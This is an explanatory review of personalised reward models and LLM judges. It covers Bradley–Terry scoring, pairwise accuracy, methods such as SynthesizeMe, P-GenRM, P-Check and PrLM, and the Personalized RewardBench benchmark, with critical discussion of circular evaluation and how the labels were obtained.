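# Scoring personalised LLM responses with personalised reward models, and the risks of a learned judge

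## What a personalised reward model is, and what its scores are used for

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer the answer. Developers of large language models train reward models on human choices between two answers to the same question, so that the model learns to predict which answer a person will pick. Most reward models learn from everyone's choices pooled together, so their scores reflect something like an average taste. A personalised reward model also takes a user profile and predicts how much that user would like the answer. The profile can contain the user's past questions, earlier choices between answers, demographic facts or a written description.

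An LLM judge does much the same job, usually without special training. It is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. For personalised grading, the prompt also contains the user's profile.

Researchers often use one learned model to grade another's personalised answers because the ideal check, comparing an answer with what the user would have written, is rarely possible. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes such user-written text as the reference where it exists, with user preferences and reward models as the alternative, and notes that few datasets contain it.

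Three datasets come up again and again in this research:

- Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.
- PRISM holds the ratings of about 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to various models, largely about values and controversial subjects.
- LaMP is a benchmark for personalised text generation. Every prompt in it belongs to a different user, who has a history but, as *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) points out, no recorded preferences between answers.

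### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, write it with the user included:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and u is the user, in practice whatever the profile contains. The function r is the reward model, and r(x, y₁, u) is its score for the first answer. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1.

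Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4 for user A. The gap is 0.8, so A prefers the first answer with probability 0.69. The same answers score 0.1 and 1.3 for user B. The gap is −1.2, so B prefers the first answer with probability 0.23.

A model without u must give each answer the same score for every user. If A and B supply equally many choices, the best it can do is match their average, 0.46, by scoring the two answers only 0.16 apart. This treats the answers as nearly equal, though neither user does. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. The pooled scores come out about equal and satisfy neither user.

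Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. Suppose three users favour the first answer by one point and a fourth favours the second by four points. The average probability of choosing the first answer is 0.55, so a pooled model ranks it higher, even though the second answer's average score is a quarter of a point higher. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from the problem that one vote per user is not enough to identify the option with the highest average value, however many users vote.

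To train a reward model, developers adjust r so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against reading the score as an absolute measure. Adding the same number to both scores does not change the difference between them, so scores of 101 and 100 on one question carry the same information as 1 and 0 on another. Xu and colleagues point out that training does not determine this offset, which can differ for every combination of question and user. In the example above, B's score of 1.3 for the second answer and A's score of 1.2 for the first therefore do not show that B is happier than A.

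The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs outside the training data for which the model gives the higher score to the answer the user chose. Guessing gives 50%. The ceiling is usually below 100% because people are not perfectly consistent. If A and B choose with the probabilities above, a model that perfectly represents both users' preferences matches A's choices 69% of the time and B's 77% of the time, or 73% on average. The pooled model scores the second answer higher for both users, and averages 54%.

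Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. On Chatbot Arena votes, Xu and colleagues measured 77% to 80% for an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the users, presumably because in many pairs most people would prefer the same answer. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, kept only Chatbot Arena pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed, and an unpersonalised judge scored 54% to 57% on those. Part of that drop comes from the filter itself, since it selects pairs that are hard for judges.

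A personalised reward model can also pick preferred answers accurately without learning the user's taste. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, reran a published personalisation method and found that its released code formatted every rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the brackets alone. When they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

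### Numbers and written reasons

A scalar reward model returns only a number, but an LLM judge can return more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM judge as a function that takes one answer, a pair or a list of answers, together with criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It can return a score, a ranking or a label, plus an explanation of the verdict and suggestions for improvement.

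A reader can check the judge's explanation and spot mistakes, such as rejecting an answer as too long for a user who asked for detail. But the explanation is also generated text, and even a plausible one may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. Scalar models give fine-grained scores and take little compute, which matters when a procedure needs thousands of scores. The distinction between judges and scalar models is loose in practice. Ryan and colleagues count a prompted judge as a kind of reward model and measure both by pairwise accuracy.

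### What people do with the scores

One use is to compare systems. Researchers give two systems the same questions from the same users, let the judge choose between the answers, and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. Unlike pairwise accuracy, which tests the judge against choices that people made, a win rate takes the judge's choices as the result and can be computed without any human choices.

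A system can also use the scores to choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N, a generator (the model that writes the answers) produces N answers to one question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* uses N = 64 and includes the user's profile in the generator's prompt, so the scorer only has to find the candidate closest to what the user would have written.

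The remaining use is training, in which the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model with good pairwise accuracy may not also do well in best-of-N and in training, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examines whether it does.

Scoring errors do more damage in best-of-N and in training than in a comparison of two finished systems, where the judge's random errors partly cancel out. Best-of-N and training favour high-scoring answers, including those that the judge overrates.

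### How different are individual users?

Personalised reward models make sense only if users disagree enough. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure this disagreement in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They selected the 115 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users in the dataset who had cast at least 25 votes, and ranked 20 language models separately for each user. They compared each personal ranking with the aggregate ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

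Gârbacea and colleagues built the rankings in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at the same rating and updates the ratings after each vote. Bradley–Terry, applied here to whole models instead of single answers, fits all of a user's votes at once. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo but only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry (95% interval −0.01 to 0.10), and 57% of users fell below 0.1 under Bradley–Terry. They conclude that a global leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

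A shortage of votes probably explains a lot of this. The average user in the study asked 59 questions, and 20 models form 190 possible pairs, so there is less than one vote for every three pairs. For a user with the minimum of 25 votes, each model appears two or three times. Some models will win or lose every comparison by luck, and Bradley–Terry gives no finite estimate for those models. Aiyer and Shao work through the simplest case, a single pair in which one side wins every time and the estimated gap becomes infinite.

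Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differ from zero, both on average and for each user, and whether the two methods differ from each other. The methods do differ, and the correlation was statistically significant for 42.6% of users with Elo but only 9.6% with Bradley–Terry. None of these tests measures how far a shortage of votes alone would lower the correlations. A more useful comparison would be a simulation in which all 115 users share the aggregate taste and cast as many votes as they really did. The simulated correlations would still be below 1, and only the amount by which the real correlations fall below the simulated ones would count as disagreement.

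Differences in taste also don't easily explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04, since both figures come from the same votes. If those votes were unrelated to the aggregate order, Elo could hardly have produced an average correlation of 0.43. Each user's Elo ratings use only that user's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards a tie, not towards the aggregate order as Gârbacea and colleagues suggest.

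Elo ratings also depend heavily on the order of the votes, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry, which replaced Elo on Chatbot Arena, as more robust, but that advantage may not hold with only two or three votes per model. Given the evidence, I would put little weight on 0.04 as a measure of how much people differ.

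Groups provide better evidence of real disagreement because they supply many votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and fitted separate rankings to subsets of the votes. Votes within one language agreed with each other far more than votes in random subsets did, which is evidence that the disagreement is not just noise. The data do not identify voters, so they cannot show how much two speakers of the same language differ.

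Evidence that reward models can learn individual preferences is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a reward model with a part shared by all users and a personal part for each user. Deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. Personalisation did not help even the 37 users with at least 250 preference pairs. The method did find preferences that the researchers had planted in PRISM data, raising accuracy from 54% to 83%, but it could still have missed weaker preferences or ones that take another form.

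*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from comparing an LLM judge that sees a person's own past judgements with one that sees other people's. Seeing the person's own judgements gives a negligible advantage with one example, but the advantage grows with more examples and is positive for 20 of 21 evaluators on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. However, few real users supply many examples. Ryan and colleagues say users typically supply 5 to 15 pairs each, and an early Arena dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite averaged fewer than three votes per user.

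### Three questions behind one score

A user who once wanted only online courses might later say that a mix of online and classroom teaching is fine, and then ask for a course recommendation. A high score for the answer could mean several things.

**Does the answer use the profile properly?** An answer that offers only online courses relies on a real but outdated fact about her. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) uses 403 scenarios of this kind to test whether judges can tell if an answer used the user's history appropriately, too little or too much. Human annotators recognised 94.4% of the answers that used it too little, while the best LLM judge recognised 63.9%.

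The Bradley–Terry formula predicts whether a particular user would prefer one response to another. She may well prefer an answer that ignores her profile, if it is clearer.

**Does the personalised response beat a generic one?** A generic response is one that the generator wrote without any information about the user. The formula can make this comparison too, but only if one of the two responses is generic. A personalised response can beat another personalised response and still be worse than a generic one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), five models wrote responses from user attributes that people had marked as relevant, and three annotators compared them with generic ones. The annotators saw only marginal benefits, and for some open-source models the personalised responses were worse.

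Pairwise accuracy on Chatbot Arena measures only how well a reward model predicts which response the user would prefer. The models there answered without a profile, so a reward model that does well has learned to choose between generic responses. It may still be poor at judging whether a personalised answer handles the profile well.

### Validity, circularity and who does the judging

A measurement is valid if its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish validity from reliability, which concerns random error. A reliable judge gives the same verdict when run again. A judge that always favours the longer answer is perfectly reliable but useless for a user who likes short ones. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) treats this correlation as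 only one aspect of validity, and adds that a valid evaluation should also consider the consequences of using the scores.

Circular evaluation threatens validity because the same model or assumptions are used both to produce an output and to measure its success. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest are defined as the relevant ones, BM25 gets a perfect score.

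Best-of-N shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reward model gives each answer a random but fixed score. A system generates 64 answers, keeps the highest-scoring one, and uses the same reward model to compare it with a fresh answer from the same generator. The selected answer wins 64 times out of 65 on average, a win rate of 98%, even though it is no better for the user on average than the fresh one.

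Real judges are better than noise, which makes the problem harder to spot. Dietz and colleagues used an LLM evaluator called Umbrela to reorder the results of systems from a 2024 search competition. Human assessors confirmed that the reordering helped, but Umbrela exaggerated the improvement when it also did the grading. It scored twelve systems above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human assessors scored them between 0.68 and 0.72. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that this circularity can also arise unintentionally, when the generator and judge share an underlying model or a similar prompt. Judges may also favour their own text or that of related models, which inflates scores even without a selection step.

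Human ratings can avoid this circularity, but it matters who gives them. A first-person judgement comes from the user for whom the system personalised the answer. In *PREFINE* (2025), for example, each annotator rated stories written to suit their own taste. The drawback is that no two people rate the same story, so the usual statistics of agreement between raters do not apply.

A third-person judgement comes from a human or model, other than the user, who has only been told about the user. All LLM judges and many human annotators judge this way. People did it well in Liu and colleagues' scenarios, where the history determines how the profile should be used. Guessing another person's preference is harder. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions on behalf of a persona unlike themselves. They said the task was difficult, sometimes skimmed the longer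 answers, and often disagreed with each other on the personalised prompts. An LLM judge's agreement with such annotators is therefore weak evidence of what the user would have chosen.

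## How a user's history becomes a grade: SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM, P-Check and PrLM

Few users write down what they want from a chatbot, so researchers usually have to work from a short record of which of two answers a user chose, without the reasons. If the chosen answer was shorter and also recommended a different restaurant, the user may have liked the length, the restaurant or both. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution, and it is hard to solve with only a handful of choices per user.

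### SynthesizeMe: a persona from past choices

SynthesizeMe, their method, writes a separate prompt for each user and gives it to an LLM judge. The judge needs no extra training. One user in the PRISM data, user1118, had talked to models about a kale salad, the football series *Welcome to Wrexham* and organised religion. SynthesizeMe sorts such a user's conversations by date. It builds the prompt from the oldest half, uses the next 20% to check drafts, and keeps the latest 30% for measuring accuracy. It then works as follows:

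1. An LLM reads one of the user's past questions and both answers, without knowing which answer the user chose. It writes one to three guesses about what this person likes and predicts the choice. If the prediction is wrong, SynthesizeMe discards the explanation.
2. SynthesizeMe does this for ten random subsets of the record. It tests each set of surviving explanations on the choices reserved for checking, and keeps the set that predicts them best.
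3. From these explanations and choices, the LLM writes a persona, a short description of the user.
4. The LLM explains the past choices again, this time with the persona in its prompt. SynthesizeMe again makes ten attempts and keeps the most useful set of worked examples.
5. The final prompt contains the persona, the examples, a new question and two answers. The judge writes its reasoning and ends with "First" or "Second".

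A correct prediction is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because a wrong explanation also leads to the right answer about half the time. The check on reserved choices should catch some wrong explanations, but for the median Chatbot Arena user in the study, who has seven choices, it uses only one or two. If ten sets of explanations were all worthless, two or three would still predict two reserved choices correctly by chance.

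Different models can produce conflicting personas from the same record. Ryan and colleagues had ten models write one for user1118. The persona from Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of Meta's models in the study, describes a user who leans towards comprehensive discussion, while the one from the larger Llama 3.1 8B describes someone who prefers efficient answers to elaborate ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version mentions art and "creating positive change", which have no obvious connection to kale or football. Gemini probably took these details from an instruction for writing personas that Ryan and colleagues had rewritten with an automatic optimiser. The version the optimiser produced with Llama 3.3 70B asks for a persona that reflects an interest in art and a wish to create positive change.

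A broader check used the sentence or two that PRISM users had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. Personas from Llama 3.3 70B matched 56% of the time. They also matched a randomly chosen user's statement 46% to 47% of the time, so much of their content seems to fit almost anyone.

### PersonalRewardBench and the 4.4% gain

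To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They started with 33,000 Arena conversations from 13,383 users and kept the 1,004 users with at least five choices. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions that leave little room for taste, such as a request to sort some numbers. This filter was 83% accurate on hand-labelled examples. Finally, they dropped the pairs on which all five LLM judges agreed, which left 1,338 Arena pairs from 131 users. The same filters left 16,705 PRISM pairs from about 720 users. The benchmark's labels are therefore human choices that were filtered using language models.

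A Llama 3.3 70B judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt reached 62.0% pairwise accuracy on the Arena pairs. The same judge scored 56.7% without information about the user and 57.6% with a running list of facts about the user, modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The reported gain of 4.4% is the difference in percentage points between the SynthesizeMe and memory versions. On PRISM, the gain over the best other version was 3.4 points.

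The memory version is also the fairer comparison. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five judges in the filter, which lowers its baseline and could exaggerate the benefit of any change to the prompt. The estimates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about ±4 points for the Arena results. Tests on other models suggest that the effect is real but modest. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Arena data, which Ryan and colleagues suspect Google had used in training. The gain was statistically significant in three of the six combinations that they ran five times.

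Most of the gain with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, comes from the worked examples. It scored 62.0% on Arena with the examples alone, the same as with the full prompt. With the persona alone it scored 53.7%, less than with no user information. The persona helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 53.7% to 57.4% with a persona it had written itself.

A reward model without any user profile beat all of these judges. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the unfiltered choices of thousands of users, and it reached 71.5% accuracy on Arena. Even on pairs selected for disagreement, a model trained on many other people's choices predicted a user's next choice better than a prompted judge that had seen that user's earlier choices. Adding SynthesizeMe prompts to the fine-tuned model raised its accuracy to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

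### P-GenRM: new criteria for every question

A SynthesizeMe persona stays the same whatever the user asks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, object that one person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones at home. Their reward model writes a new persona for each question, using three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It derives criteria from the persona, with weights that add up to 100. It then scores each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion and calculates a weighted average.

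For one user's request to recommend music, P-GenRM gave helpfulness a weight of 30, factual accuracy 20 and fluency 15, with smaller weights for creativity, diversity, values and safety. For the same user's question about whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it kept helpfulness at 30, dropped creativity and diversity, and added "philosophical engagement" with a weight of 15. According to the written analysis, this user cares much more about values on ethical topics. But the analysis doesn't affect the score, and the weight for values, which does, is lower on the moral question (5) than on the music request (10).

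The training has three stages, which mix human and model labels:

- In supervised training, P-GenRM learns to imitate evaluations written by o3, an OpenAI model that sees both the user's past choices and their stated preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues filter these evaluations before using them.
- In reinforcement learning, P-GenRM has to manage with past choices alone. It earns 1 point for scoring the user's chosen answer above the rejected one, and up to 0.5 points from an LLM judge that checks whether the evaluation covers the user's explicit preferences. These preferences can themselves be synthetic, in which case an LLM has inferred them from the user's history.
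- In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually rises and the LLM judge's points disappear, so the reward for content depends only on the human choice.

The table shows accuracies from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own runs on PersonalRewardBench, all with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
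| Fine-tuned reward model without user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with test-time scaling | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The headline gain of 2.31% is the average gain over the fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe, across both datasets and two model sizes. The gain over a prompted judge is far larger. Reward models that learn a vector for each user scored only 57% to 58% in these runs.

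Writing a new persona for each question may not explain all of P-GenRM's lead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this step separately by giving o3 either their prompt or a SynthesizeMe prompt. Their prompt scored 1.4 points higher on Arena and 5.4 points higher on PRISM. But it also has slots for the user's stated wishes and for ratings of qualities such as fluency and factual accuracy. PRISM collects this information and SynthesizeMe does not use it, so it could account for some of the larger gap on PRISM.

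The number of past choices also affects accuracy. P-GenRM's accuracy on Arena was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern, but it is still surprising that the third choice added eight points and the fourth added none.

### Prototypes and test-time user-based scaling

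Three choices can easily mislead, so P-GenRM also draws on similar users. To find them, Zhang, Lin and colleagues convert every inferred persona into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard clustering method sorts the embeddings into 50 groups. The centre of each group is a "prototype", meant to represent a type of user.

Similar descriptions do not guarantee similar choices, so training then adjusts the prototypes. The procedure combines a prototype with the current question and the most relevant of a user's past choices, and uses the result to score the chosen and rejected answers. It moves the prototype to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer, while penalties keep the prototype near the centre of its group. After each round, the procedure reassigns every persona to the group with the nearest prototype.

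Test-time user-based scaling means doing more computation when a new answer arrives. P-GenRM evaluates the answer m times from the user's own record, with a newly generated persona and criteria each time. It also finds the n most similar users in the same group and evaluates the answer once from each of their records. The final score is

s = (1/m) × (sum of the m scores from the user's own record) + (1/n) × (sum of the n scores from similar users' records)

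P-GenRM predicts what each similar user would think of the answer, which none of them has seen. The second term therefore adds more predictions by the same model, based on other people's choices.

The two averages count equally, whatever m and n are. Suppose the first answer scores 7.2 and the second 6.8 using the user's own record, but 6.0 and 6.6 using similar users' records. The second answer then wins by 13.4 to 13.2, although it scores lower on the user's own record.

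The best of the nine settings used 16 evaluations from the user's own record and 8 from similar users. It raised accuracy by 3.2 points on Arena and 2.7 on PRISM, which is the reported gain of about 3%. Picking the best of nine probably overstates the benefit slightly. Using 32 evaluations from the user's own record alone did almost as well, with 75.6% and 67.7%. Similar users therefore save some computation, but there is little evidence that they add information. With 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy on both datasets fell slightly below that of P-GenRM without scaling. With similar users alone, accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%.

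### P-Check: weighting criteria by what they separate

*P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) also generates criteria for each question, but it trains a separate small model to write them and leaves the scoring to an ordinary LLM judge. Seo and Lee first tested whether judges can find the right criteria themselves. Given a user's history and a question, LLM judges had to pick between a checklist that justified the user's actual choice and one that justified the opposite, and they did little better than guessing. Giving the judges the right checklist made them much better at predicting users' choices, while a written persona helped only slightly.

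To produce training data, GPT-4o-mini summarises a user's history and writes criteria that the chosen answer meets and the rejected one fails. Many of these criteria describe general quality or trivial details. Seo and Lee therefore find users with very different tastes and have an LLM write answers to the same question for three of them. They add these answers to the rejected one to form a pool of negatives. A criterion gets a high weight if it helps the chosen answer score higher than the answers in this pool.

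An LLM scores every answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Seo and Lee divide the negatives' average total score by the chosen answer's total score, then repeat the calculation without one criterion. The more the ratio rises, the more that criterion matters.

In one example, a user who likes concrete, organised facts asks about Guns N' Roses. Across six criteria, the chosen answer scores 42 points and the rejected one 21, a rejected-to-chosen ratio of 0.50. The answers score 9 and 2 on structure, and removing that criterion raises the ratio to 19/33, or 0.58. They score 8 and 7 on diversity of content, and removing that criterion lowers the ratio to 14/34, or 0.41. From this pair alone, the formula would give structure a high weight and diversity none.

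The trained checklist generator has to predict the weights before it receives any answers. It labels each criterion essential, important or optional, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 in the final score. In this example it labelled both structure and diversity important. The weighted totals were 30.0 for the chosen answer and 13.1 for the rejected one, so the verdict was right anyway.

A mistaken checklist can make the judge favour the wrong reply by a wide margin. Another user, who generally liked factual answers, asked whether animals go to heaven or hell. P-Check listed scientific consensus and empirical evidence as essential criteria. The user had preferred a personal answer about animals going to "a happy place", but the judge gave it 8.5 and gave 20.1 to a reply that declined to take a view.

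With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, P-Check raised accuracy on PRISM from 52.8% to 65.1%, about the same as P-GenRM without scaling. The weights account for a good part of this gain, since accuracy fell to 60.0% without them. On Arena, P-Check reached 61.6%, well below P-GenRM's 72.7%, but Seo and Lee trained P-Check only on PRISM users, while P-GenRM's training covered both datasets.

### Criteria from a user's own writing

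A user's past texts can serve as the record when there are no recorded choices. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. Its system, PARL, reads up to ten of a user's past texts and proposes criteria. It keeps only the criteria that the past texts consistently satisfy, which removes habits that appeared just once.

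Consistency is not enough, because a criterion like "uses clear language" would pass the check for almost everyone. During training, Qiu and colleagues therefore take a more recent text by the same user, have several models write competing versions, and reward criteria that score the user's text above all of them. Without this comparison, the system learned criteria for Amazon reviews that practically every text satisfied, whether the user or a model had written it.

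With the contrast, the criteria easily separate a user's writing from generic text, but only just from a good imitation. Of users' own Amazon reviews, 93.1% met all the criteria for their author, compared with 27.2% of reviews that a model wrote without user information and 90.5% of the best imitations, which came from a model trained on users' reviews. The gap between users' own writing and the best imitations was 7.8 points for Reddit posts and 1.8 for headlines.

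The competing texts in training all come from models, so a criterion could succeed by detecting human writing in general, without capturing anything particular to the user. Comparing each user's text with other people's texts on the same topic would test for this. How people write can also differ from what they like to read. Someone who writes rambling reviews may still want short answers from a chatbot.

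### PrLM: a reward model that never sees the user

In *PrLM*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a generator to reason about a user's profile before writing. They used three LaMP tasks: writing news headlines, titling academic papers and paraphrasing tweets. LaMP contains no recorded preferences, which are the usual training data for a personalised reward model.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues made their own training pairs. For each of 5,000 questions, an LLM wrote one answer with the user's profile in the prompt and one without. They labelled the answer written with the profile as better, and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train BERT, a small language model for reading text, to score it higher. As they describe it, though, the reward model's input is only the question and the answer, so in the notation of the first section it computes r(x, y) instead of r(x, y, u).

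Suppose one researcher likes dry titles and another likes puns. With their profiles in the prompt, the LLM writes a dry title for the first researcher and a pun for the second. Both titles are labelled "better" because the LLM wrote them with a profile. If the two researchers submitted the same abstract and the LLM swapped their titles, the reward model would give each title the same score as before, unless the question itself contained a clue about who was asking.

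The labels would be a problem even if the reward model were given the profile. An answer is labelled better because the LLM had access to the profile, whether or not it used the profile well. An answer that relied on an outdated fact or exaggerated a habit would still be a positive example. The reward model can learn from such pairs only how this LLM's output changes when a profile is in the prompt.

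Some of those changes may have little to do with personal taste. ROUGE-1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each output's words overlap with those the user wrote. For headlines, the untrained generator scored 1.3 without a profile and 8.2 with five randomly selected items from one. The low first score suggests that many outputs barely resembled headlines, and that the past items mainly showed the model what the task was. A reward model could then pick the "better" answer by its format, much as the released code in the first section allowed a model to pick winners by their brackets.

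The generator does get information about users from elsewhere, because its input includes the profile and most of its reward comes from overlap with the user's real text. The personalisation score has a weight of only 0.1, but including it raised ROUGE-1 from 11.0 to 12.0 for headlines, from 35.1 to 36.7 for titles and from 34.0 to 36.0 for tweets. The users wrote the reference texts, so these gains are evidence that the reward model helped in training. It may have done so by training the generator to use the profile or to produce the right format.

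Another result suggests that much of PrLM's overall gain does not come from personalisation. On academic titles, the trained generator scored 34.4 without any profile, while the untrained generator scored 31.4 with the best method of selecting past items. With a profile, the trained generator's score ranged from 33.2 with randomly selected items, slightly worse than with no profile, to 37.2 with the best selection method.

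### Where the labels come from

All of these systems learn from examples labelled better or worse, and what a score means depends on who or what supplied the labels.

| System | Labelled better | Labelled worse | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | The answer the user chose | The answer the user rejected | The user would choose this answer |
| P-GenRM | The answer the user chose | The answer the user rejected | The user would choose this answer, going by criteria that language models helped to shape |
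| P-Check | The answer the user chose | The rejected answer, plus answers a model wrote for users with other tastes | The answer meets criteria that explained similar choices |
| PARL | A text the user wrote | Texts that models wrote | The text resembles the user's writing |
| PrLM's reward model | An LLM's answer with a profile | The same LLM's answer without one | The text looks like this LLM's output when it has a profile |

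Labels from a model can be useful. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the human choices from P-GenRM's reinforcement learning and kept only the LLM judge's points, its accuracy on human choices in Arena still rose from 66.8% to 69.1%. PrLM's reward model was not tested on human choices, so we know its effect on the generator but not how often it prefers the answer a user would choose.

The same reward model can also be tested against different kinds of labels. On PersonalRewardBench, P-GenRM's accuracy measures agreement with users. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested it on LaMP-QA, a set of personalised questions without recorded choices. They had six LLMs write answers and three LLMs grade them against criteria for each user, and P-GenRM then had to reproduce the resulting ranking of the six models. Two of the graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote answers. P-GenRM's average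 rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With six models to rank, the correlation in each subject area can change only in steps of 0.057, so the lead amounts to a single step in one of the three areas. No user took part, so even a clear lead would have shown only agreement with the three graders.

Other common benchmarks have no real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalised reward models on three of them. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 construct users who care about different aspects of quality. PersonalLLM simulates each user with a different combination of existing reward models, so a method that does well on it has learned to predict which responses a particular combination would score higher.

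## Personalized RewardBench: testing judges on answers that differ in fit to the user

A user may prefer one answer to another because it suits their taste or because it is better in general. *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark that Qiyao Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Davis released in April 2026, is designed to test only how well a judge recognises taste. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with two answers that are meant to be equally good in general. One meets the asker's criteria and the other avoids them, so in principle a judge can tell which is better only by working out what the asker wants.

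### Building the pairs

The questions, profiles and criteria come from an earlier dataset, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), built from posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title that states the question and a description in which the asker explains the problem. *LaMP-QA* uses the title as the question and hides the description from the systems under test. For the test questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each description into criteria, a list of about five things that the answer should address. The user profile consists of the asker's earlier posts, and Ma and colleagues use the ten most relevant ones.

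The criteria are therefore based on what a real user wrote about the same question, which few personalised benchmarks can offer. Askers on StackExchange can also mark an answer as accepted, but Salemi and Zamani chose not to rely on that because an asker sees only a few of the possible answers. Two annotators checked the criteria for 100 questions and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. The annotators were instructed to rate each list of criteria by how many of the important needs in the description it covered, so a list that covered all of them and added some trivial ones could still have received a 5.

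Ma and colleagues generated each answer by giving Gemini 3 Flash the question, the profile and the criteria, and asking for a personalised response of at most 100 words. The prompt for the chosen answer described the criteria as things the user expects to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer described them as things the user does not expect and the answer should avoid. Both answers use the profile, so neither is generic. The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell which of two personalised answers covers what the user wants to know this time.

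In one example, a student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The criteria include communicating with the supervisor, comparing research methods and finding a middle ground. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a move towards a field the student finds exciting. The rejected answer also recommends moving towards that field and mentions the student's interest in computing, but does not address whether to tell the supervisor.

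A judge that knows nothing about this student still has a good reason to prefer the chosen answer, because the other one doesn't answer the question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion about the supervisor overlaps with ordinary professional etiquette, but the problem seems to go further. A model that has to avoid everything the asker wants to know can easily fail to answer the question.

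### Human ratings of the two answers

Five annotators divided the pairs and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, helpfulness and how well it met the criteria. They explained what was wrong with unsatisfactory answers, and Ma and colleagues used these comments to regenerate answers in 156 pairs, and then again in 26. The chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 on the criteria in the three subject areas, and the rejected answers between 1.44 and 1.49.

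Ma and colleagues' ratings don't quite support their conclusion that the two answers are equivalent in general quality and differ only in personal fit. The chosen answers scored higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject area. The largest gap was in helpfulness for questions on society and culture, where the chosen answers averaged 4.97 and the rejected ones 4.30.

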